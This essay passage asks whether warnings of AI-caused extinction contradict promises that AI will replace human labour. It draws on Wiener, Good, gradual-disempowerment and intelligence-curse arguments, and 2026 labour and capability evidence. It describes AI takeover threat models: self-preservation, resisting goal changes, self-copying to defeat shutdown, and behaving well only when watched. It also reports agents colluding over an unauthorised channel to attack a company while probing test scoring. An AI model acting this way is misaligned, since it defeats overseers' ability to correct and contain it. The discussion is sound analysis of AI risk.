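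An AI would need much the same abilities to take control from people as to replace their labour. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions strategic planning, persuasion, skill in financial markets and breaking into computer systems. Companies already pay people for all four. Security firms, for example, break into their clients' systems to test the defences.

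A capable AI wouldn't necessarily have a motive to cause harm, so the argument for catastrophe needs more steps, which Swoboda and colleagues set out. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and could no longer eat. Whatever goal an AI has, it will have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop anyone changing the goal, because each of these makes success more likely. If it can also improve its own design, it may soon become more capable than the people in charge of it, who would then notice the mistake in its goal but fail to correct it. As Altman noted in 2015, the AI wouldn't need to hate people for this to happen.

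The two forecasts therefore share a premise, but neither follows from it alone. Cost, law and customers' preferences can still keep AI out of jobs it can do. AI would cause extinction only if it also pursued a harmful goal, or served people who had one, and nobody could stop it.

Some sceptics about extinction link the two predictions even more closely. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and lay cables. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. It could treat people as superfluous only if machines did all of this work. They offered this as reassurance, since robotics was progressing much more slowly than software and people could intervene at each major step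 towards a fully automated economy. But if they are right, extinction by this route would come after the replacement of human labour, so someone who predicted both would be describing two stages of one process.

Swoboda and colleagues think these opportunities to intervene are less secure than they look. A superintelligent system could trade, deceive people or hack its way to resources that nobody had agreed to give it, and could store copies of itself in many places so that switching it off would fail. This is a fair objection to relying on an off switch, but it doesn't fully answer the point about dependence, because the system would still need people to repair power stations and maintain its hardware until machines could do that work. An AI that killed everybody before then would not outlast us for long, so one that planned ahead would have reason to wait.

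### Wiener and Good

The two ideas appeared together long before there was an AI industry. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automatic machinery to bring an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that more can come out of a machine than people have put into it. Programs that played draughts had already shown this. They adjusted their strategy based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them.

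Wiener thought such machines were dangerous because they were competent and fast. A factory owner who programmed his bottle plant for maximum production might be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. In both cases the machine does the task better than a person could, and people understand what it is doing too late to intervene.

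Wiener's 1960 paper has little about employment, so readers also need his book to find both forecasts. The British statistician I. J. Good made both in one short passage. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine able to design a better machine. An “explosion” would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result would be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

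He returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was “docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control”. People often quote this line without its condition. Good also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one “megakeynes”. But he added that “the sign is uncertain”, since the human race might become redundant.

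Good's joke about Keynes separates the question of how large the effect of such a machine would be from the question of whether it would be good or bad. Critics of the AI industry tend to confuse the two. Someone who is confident that the effect would be large but unsure whether it would be good can talk about both enormous benefits and enormous dangers without changing their mind.

Neither man ran an AI company, so it is harder to treat the pairing as an invention of today's companies. But Good wanted funding for the research, and he opened the 1965 paper by asserting that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was also wrong about dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if people managed it that century at all, would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant 1989 at the latest. The history shows that a clever,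 independent person could hold both forecasts, but it is no evidence that either will come true.

### The probabilities

In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 50 percent chance to AI that can do nearly all human work, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if that AI arrives. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2), and the chance that AI replaces human labour without a catastrophe is 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8). In the remaining 50 percent of cases, neither happens. The three outcomes add up to 100 percent, so these beliefs are consistent.

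The example leaves out some possibilities. Employers might choose not to use the AI even if it could do the work, and a weaker AI might help somebody cause a catastrophe. Including these possibilities would add outcomes to the list but wouldn't make the forecasts contradict each other.

| Illustrative beliefs | Catastrophe | Replacement without catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of the AI; 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 10% | 40% | 50% |
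| 80% chance of the AI; 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| 50% chance of the AI; 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 2.5% | 47.5% | 50% |

If rapid progress persuades this person to raise the chance of capable AI from 50 to 80 percent, both forecasts rise. If better safety methods cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent, the extinction forecast falls and the labour forecast rises. A critic who wants to lower both forecasts has to dispute the estimate of how capable AI will become.

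Some pairs of beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose an executive tells customers that he is 90 percent confident AI will bring prosperity for everyone, and tells a conference that he sees a 25 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster would rule out shared prosperity, his probabilities add up to 115 percent. He can assign shared prosperity at most 75 percent, and only if he rules out every other outcome, such as AI that disappoints everybody or makes only a few people rich.

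He might reply that he meant 90 percent on condition that people avoid the disaster. His beliefs would then be consistent, with the overall chance of shared prosperity at 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 percent. But his customers heard only the 90 percent figure, so he made a future that is about twice as likely as not sound nearly certain.

None of the speakers quoted so far has given that pair of numbers. Altman's old figure of 2 percent for extinction is compatible with 90 percent confidence in prosperity. The mistake is easier to make in words, as when someone writes that AI *will* make everyone rich and that it *could* kill everyone. A person who puts the risk of extinction at one in four is not justified in using "will" for the benefits.

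### The obedient worker and the uncontrollable agent

The arithmetic doesn't resolve the harder objection that a company can't sell AI as an obedient worker while warning that nobody may be able to control it. According to this objection, nobody would hire a system that people have reason to fear.

Wiener saw this tension and compared it to slavery. He wrote that slavery is wrong because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory. The owner wants a slave who is both subservient and intelligent enough to help him, but “complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together”. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. On his account, pointing out this conflict isn't self-contradictory, though promising to supply such a servant may be.

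Developers usually reply that people can control today's AI but may not be able to control future AI. A user who asks for a letter or a piece of code can read it or run it, and reject it if it is wrong. That works as long as the user can tell good work from bad, has time to check, and can stop the system. A more capable system can produce work that its user doesn't understand, faster than anyone can check it. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes the problem as AI that becomes incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want, a mismatch that does little harm while the AI is weak.

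This reply removes the formal contradiction, because the obedient system and the uncontrollable one exist at different times. But it also limits what a company can promise. The forecast that AI will do nearly all human work is about future systems too, since those on sale in 2026 can't do it. A company therefore can't promise the abilities of future systems together with the obedience of present ones. It can only say that AI will do the work for us if developers learn to control it, and may destroy us if they don't.

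Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke about the risk in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned in alarm. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His beliefs are consistent with each other, but if Anthropic promised customers a future workforce of superintelligent machines without mentioning that nobody yet knew how to control them, that promise would be inconsistent with what he said.

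An employer might also hire an uncontrollable system without realising it. A system could behave well at work because it had the aims its developers intended or because misbehaving would get it switched off, and the employer couldn't tell which from its behaviour. This explains how AI could be both widely employed and dangerous. But people who use the explanation too freely end up counting any behaviour as evidence of danger, because they take good behaviour as a sign of cunning. Mechanize's founders had some reason to complain about unfalsifiable stories. To answer them, people who expect AI to turn on us should be able to name a result that would reassure them, such as an AI that followed its instructions in tests where it had a real opportunity to disobey and no sign that anyone was watching.

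The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, found a different inconsistency in the standard argument. They argued that the claim that AI could outwit humanity depends on its having general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. But the claim that it could pursue any goal, however stupid, treats intelligence as only skill in choosing means. Applied to work, their objection would be that an AI wise enough to replace a judge should also see that killing everyone is wrong. The best reply is that understanding a value doesn't make anyone share it. A good fraud investigator, for example, understands what a fraudster wants without sharing that desire. This may not satisfy Müller and Cannon, since investigators can also reflect on their own aims, but it does show that professional competence doesn't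 guarantee good intentions.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, tries to separate useful AI systems from dangerous ones. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of software developers use such agents every day. Newport says OpenAI examined tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. He argues that the agents that frighten people also have hacking tools, a language model with its safeguards removed, few or no checks on their actions, and permission to run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

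If Newport is right, the companies could sell the obedient worker and never build the uncontrollable agent. His distinction works well for hacking tools and missing safeguards, which a head of purchasing doesn't need, but less well for long periods without supervision. An agent that stops every few minutes for approval can help a worker, but to replace her it has to work for days by itself. So the closer a company comes to replacing workers rather than assisting them, the more it needs at least one feature that Newport considers dangerous.

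### Are both forecasts inflated?

The accusation that both forecasts are exaggerated took its present form in March 2023, in an argument over the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a six-month pause. The letter began from the premise that AI systems were becoming “human-competitive at general tasks”. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us, or risk losing control.

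The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its signatories were not asking anyone to withdraw existing products. The pause therefore relied on the same distinction between systems we can live with and systems we might not control. Swoboda and colleagues noted that no leading developer joined the pause.

In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024), the economist Avi Goldfarb treated the signatories' questions as matters for research. He asked whether AI would greatly improve productivity and, if so, which forces would dominate its effect on inequality. These questions are useful because the drafters had gone straight from what machines could do to what would happen to all the jobs.

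Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, rejected the premise. In a reply that Gebru's research institute posted within days (DAIR, 2023), they called it dangerous to distract ourselves with “a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse”. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what automated systems can do, encourages people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT, and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They also described harm to workers, such as gig workers who struggle to pay their bills and people who have post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output. They blamed employers and developers for these harms, which don't require a machine that can do everybody's job.

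Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as gradually. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products around it, and workers and institutions have to change their habits, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, since a very capable system can still do little damage if people limit what it is allowed to do. If they are right, AI will transform work without replacing most workers, and a sudden loss of control is unlikely.

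Newport took the boldest position in September 2026, writing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that AI will solve the problem by improving itself as a story futurists have told since the 1960s, which is a fair description of Good's papers. One of his readers objected that the best models had gone from less than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 to solving it completely by September. That slightly overstated the result. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent on its standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The rise was still extraordinary for six months, and it should make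 anyone cautious about saying which advances are far away.

### The evidence from 2026

Both forecasts depend on how long a task AI can complete, because a system must be able to complete long tasks either to do a person's job or to carry out a plan against its owners. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

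Those numbers are strong evidence that capable agents exist, but weaker evidence that AI will soon do nearly all work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and they have clear measures of success, which many jobs lack. An employee who failed at half of her two-day assignments would soon lose her job, although a company might tolerate that failure rate from a machine if checking the results was cheap.

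Figures on firms and workers are relevant almost entirely to the labour forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These figures look much more like the gradual spread that Narayanan and Kapoor described than the end of human employment.

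Young workers may be feeling the effects earlier. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs better than Altman's relief that he had been wrong. But the gap alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused, and the researchers did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

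Slow adoption is less reassuring about extinction than about jobs. A developer can build a dangerous system and run it in its own data centre before any employer has bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that offices will adopt AI slowly and still be wrong about catastrophe, if it began inside a developer's laboratory.

Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief Independent Investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

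Newport blames the experimenters, who in his view gave the agents dangerous tools, removed restrictions and isolated them poorly. He expects more such incidents, and regards them as a reason to fear computer attacks rather than extinction. That is a reasonable reading of the outcome, since the agents did not try to take over anything beyond what seemed useful for the test, and OpenAI was able to contain them. But the agents did cooperate to pursue a goal past the limits people had set, which is the behaviour that those who warn of catastrophe expect from more capable systems. Their argument also takes negligence into account, since people in a hurry will probably supervise those systems too.

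The same fault can make AI harder to sell. *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Disobedience of this kind makes catastrophe more likely and the replacement of workers less likely, at least until developers fix it. If they stop the visible disobedience without correcting the aims behind it, employers will be willing to use the system while people still have reason to fear it.

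## Whether replacing human labour is itself part of the danger

The dangers described so far come mostly from AI that disobeys instructions. Some researchers also expect harm from AI that follows instructions, if it does all the work. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and AI that replaced human labour would remove much of that need. On this view, the loss of work would help cause the catastrophe.

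### Losing control without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. They begin by asking why these systems serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also unintentionally, because these systems can't run unless enough people take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended influence is greater, and that we overlook it because every society has had it.

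In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies pay people, who spend the money on things they want, such as coffee, which gives other companies a reason to supply them. If AI does the work, companies stop paying those wages. Managers who would rather keep their staff will lose business to rivals who replace theirs, and students will see little point in spending years on a skill that AI may soon supply more cheaply. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or benefits but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as GDP soars.

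Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff their offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. Automated weapons and policing would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they begin. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws.

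The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of followers, which has limited the harm that bad ideas can do. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave like Sydney. But Sydney did little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, and it was spread mostly by people.

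Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising to protect it, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income replaces their wages but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, as long as managers, ministers and customers keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better.

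Kulveit and colleagues call the result an existential catastrophe because people could never regain control, even if they survived in comfort. They think it could plausibly end in extinction too, since people who control no resources can't be sure of getting food. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He thought the last survivors would probably die between 2040 and 2050. His estimate is one person's judgement about something without precedent, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own.

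### The intelligence curse

Oil states are a partial precedent. These rentier states get most of their income from a natural resource, not from taxing citizens, so their rulers gain little by educating the population. The result is often poverty and bad government, which economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts something similar for governments and companies that get their income from AI. Laine had argued in an earlier essay that replacing labour with AI would reduce society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power, and Drago coined the name for this effect.

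Oil doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and the rate was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

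Drago and Laine doubt that fear would restrain a government with AI, because such a government could detect nearly every threat and use autonomous drones against an uprising. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because even an oil state needs some people to run it, and its rulers know the oil will run out.

The comparison is imperfect because an oilfield holds its value without much effort from its owner, while an AI company has to keep ahead of its competitors. Competition might push prices down until customers received most of the benefit, leaving governments with fewer large profits to tax. But that would not restore the value of human labour, so governments would still have less reason to invest in workers.

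An example with invented numbers shows how the balance of power could change. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $12 billion from companies and $88 billion from people's pay, spending and property. The company share is close to the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which Drago and Laine put at 11.5 percent for 2022. If everyone stopped working for a month, the government could lose about $7 billion in taxes on people, and some company taxes too, because nobody would be running the companies.

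Years later, AI does nearly all the work. AI companies now pay $80 billion a year in tax, and people pay $20 billion, mostly when they buy things. The government spends $60 billion a year on a basic income for everyone. A strike would cost the government almost nothing, and if people also stopped buying things, it would lose less than $2 billion a month. But if the government stopped paying the basic income, people would lose $5 billion a month and have little else to live on.

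Citizens could still withhold their votes, obedience, military service and consent to nearby data centres. Their votes would count as long as the government respected the result. One reason governments respect elections today is that soldiers and taxpayers might not tolerate a stolen one. A government with automated forces and income from AI companies would have less reason to fear either group. AI companies would gain the leverage that citizens had lost. A company that supplied a tenth of the national budget could seek favours by threatening to move abroad.

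The example describes a government that depends on fewer people, which is bad for everyone else but is not extinction. When a LessWrong reader objected that *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid mentioning extinction, the reply was that the series was mainly for a different audience, and that lesser catastrophes were reason enough for the safety work it recommended. For those catastrophes to lead to human extinction, the AI's owners would also have to lose control of it.

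### Automating the decisions

Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw who calls himself a doomer, argues that the owners would lose control. He pointed out in an online discussion that "all tasks" includes managerial, political and strategic decisions, so automating all tasks implies that AI takes over. He imagines a company that has automated every job except the chief executive's. The automated work is done at machine speed but then has to wait for her, so a competitor that also automates its chief executive can push her company out of the market.

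Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply this to the whole economy. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. OpenAI's charter defines AGI similarly, but with "most" in place of "every". They argue that slower human decision-makers would hold back growth so severely that somebody would eventually remove them. They also expect the change to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would grow much faster than ours.

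Growiec's argument works well against routine supervision, where a person approves each step, but it is weaker against human control of rare, important decisions. Shareholders already leave nearly everything to managers while keeping the power to dismiss them, and they could do the same with an AI chief executive without slowing it down much. That power would protect them only if they could tell when the AI was working against them and had something better to replace it with. Growiec can reasonably doubt both conditions, but those doubts are about whether people can understand and correct AI, which the phrase "all tasks" doesn't settle.

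### Pensioners, owners and voters

Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them, which is an obvious objection to the whole argument. But pensioners live in countries that run on other people's work, and many of those workers are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves. A government that robbed the old would anger the workers it needed. Pensioners' influence therefore doesn't show that people could keep theirs if everybody stopped working.

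Norway is a better test, since it gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the best-governed countries in the world. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies beforehand did not. They therefore think the curse can be broken, either by good institutions or by an economy that still depends on people's work. But Norway still needs its people to work, and no country has yet tried to remain a democracy without needing its people's work.

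People might also keep their power by owning the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership isn't enough in a period of rapid growth. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of their descendants stayed comfortable for generations. If humanity declined as they did, it would lose control of its future, which is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't be extinct. For extinction, AI systems or their owners would also have to take people's property or price them out of what they need to live.

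Economists disagree about whether wages would collapse. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, gives three reasons why some work might be left for people: they may have a comparative advantage in it, customers may prefer a human, or society may insist on human moral judgement. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also disputes the claim that labour's share of income could fall to zero.

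Comparative advantage means that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything, because your time is better spent on what you do best. It guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the other person's wage will be enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of a cook's work for 50 cents, nobody who cares only about the meal will pay the cook more than 50 cents an hour. A preference for human cooks could raise her wage, as long as enough customers still had money to spend.

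Rising wages wouldn't settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, wages could be highest shortly before they collapse. But the model assumes that the share of tasks machines can't do shrinks to zero, and those who expect some work to remain reject that assumption.

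Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people would resist. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of describing feedback that makes things worse while ignoring feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People react to a technology before it arrives. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could set off a conflict long before AI had that ability.

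Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that countries that held back would lose ground to those that did not. They think people can still intervene, and suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such measures mostly to buy time. Jedlička is right that they say little about how a mass movement might change the outcome. His argument makes the smooth decline they describe seem less likely, but he expects major social conflict instead, so the future does not look much safer.

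### Using the unemployed to stop AI

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred look for a way to use this conflict to win a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to build support. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident may look like a fixable fault, a large one may come too late to help, and a deceptive AI may give no warning. They think unemployment would work better, because millions of lost jobs would be hard to dismiss as a glitch and unions could organise the unemployed across borders.

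The plan works only if jobs disappear quickly. When they disappear slowly, governments can offer small concessions and workers blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments and more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. They defend the suggestion partly by arguing that society generally allows companies to replace workers with machines.

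Their plan also requires one group of safety campaigners to speed up automation while another organises the workers it harms, and they leave open whether this could stay secret. It probably couldn't. If it came out, unions would have good reason to break with allies who had helped put their members out of work, and critics who accuse people worried about extinction of not caring about workers would have written evidence, which they usually lack.

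In response to the objection that dangerous AI might arrive before mass unemployment, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors will pay for powerful models only if earlier ones make money by replacing workers. But a company can also attract investment by selling AI that helps workers, or by promising to replace them later, so dangerous AI might still come first.

### Unions and safety campaigners in 2026

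A less devious alliance already exists. In January 2026 a coalition that the Future of Life Institute helped to organise met in New Orleans to complete a statement of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists individual supporters as different as Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and Yoshua Bengio.

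The coalition rejected a “race to replace” people as carers and companions and then “in most jobs and decision-making roles” in the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute published. It warned that this would concentrate power in “unaccountable institutions and their machines”. This is much the same worry as gradual disempowerment. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, connected jobs with superintelligence more directly. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* quotes him as saying that companies openly want to build it and that it “by definition, can replace every human job”.

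The allies agree more about replacement than about extinction. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that at a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten asked Congress to ensure that a human being was in charge of society, “not a robot and not a chatbot”. According to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, the union leaders renewed Sanders' call to pause AI development until there were safety nets for displaced workers. Safety nets would address fears about lost income, but not fears of extinction or the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that dependence on the state is part of the problem.

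In Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, spoke about surveillance, workplace safety and dismissal by app. She wanted AI to augment workers, and described the unions as "anti-greed" and not against technology. Unions also stand to gain jobs from AI. According to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, nurses, professors and flight attendants support a proposed moratorium on new data centres, while Shuler and the building trades oppose it. The electricians' union tells its members that a ban would eliminate well-paid work.

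Sanders, who proposed the moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has since warned about both dangers. He spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in September. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defended his warning of grave risks to humanity against others on the left who call such alarm an exaggeration that benefits the technology companies. Phillips wanted unions and government regulators to confront the dangers together.

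### Who has to answer the argument

People can warn about both extinction and the replacement of human labour without contradicting themselves. Growiec supports a pause in the race to AGI, and fears that the spread of human rights and welfare states could reverse once nobody needs skilled workers. He opposes full automation because he thinks it leads to AI takeover. Sanders, Hinton and Bengio can also object to both dangers consistently, whether or not they think one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning doesn't depend on such a link, since they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone whatever has happened to jobs.

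The argument creates a problem for anyone who warns of catastrophe and also promises that AI will do all the work. Without it, they could say that the promise describes the future in which developers learn to control AI. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control of their future even if every AI system followed its instructions. In the earlier example, someone gives a 10 percent chance to catastrophe and a 40 percent chance to full replacement without one. If half of those apparently good futures end in gradual disempowerment, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent and the chance of the promised future falls to 20.

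He can reply that the argument is wrong, and the disputes about wages and democracy give him some grounds. He can promise less, as OpenAI now does when it says that people will still set the direction. Or he can explain how people would keep their power once nobody needed their work. Promising them money doesn't explain this, because in the milder version of gradual disempowerment people lose power despite being rich. Altman's "universal prosperity" is therefore an incomplete answer, as is the suggestion by one of Mechanize's founders that people could live on dividends and welfare.

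Musk has the most to explain, because he warns of extinction and has also predicted a time when no job is needed. Amodei has less to explain, because he has presented job losses as a danger and Anthropic told investors that it would make knowledge workers more productive. But he will have more to explain if Anthropic's customers use its models to replace those workers.

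## Whether the fear and the hope come from one set of values

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres agree with the defenders that fearing AGI does not really contradict wanting it to do everything. They think both attitudes come from a single vision of the future, and they object to that vision.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human bodies and minds until people become "posthuman", with far longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps new senses. Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, added a libertarian faith in free markets. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring about the Singularity, followed by radical abundance. Cosmists want to settle space, upload minds to computers and eventually redesign the universe. The other letters stand for Rationalism, effective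 altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarises Gebru and Torres's four reasons for grouping the seven ideologies together. In their view, the ideologies have common roots and overlapping members, their followers expect either paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes are widespread among them, and billionaires have given the ideologies great influence over the technology industry.

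It is less clear who counts as a believer. Early in the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. By the looser definition, a doctor who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities through effective altruism would count, even if she did not want to live for ever or settle another planet. In a discussion with Torres, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru conceded that the “REAL” part of the acronym did not have to be transhumanist. She thought all seven ideologies involved trying to maximise some quantity, such as happiness. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but that people could be transhumanists, effective altruists or longtermists without being utilitarians.

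### The descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton and his followers encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children, and tried to stop those they considered unfit from having any. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They place modern transhumanism in the second wave, whose advocates hoped that genetic engineering and other new technologies would let them improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

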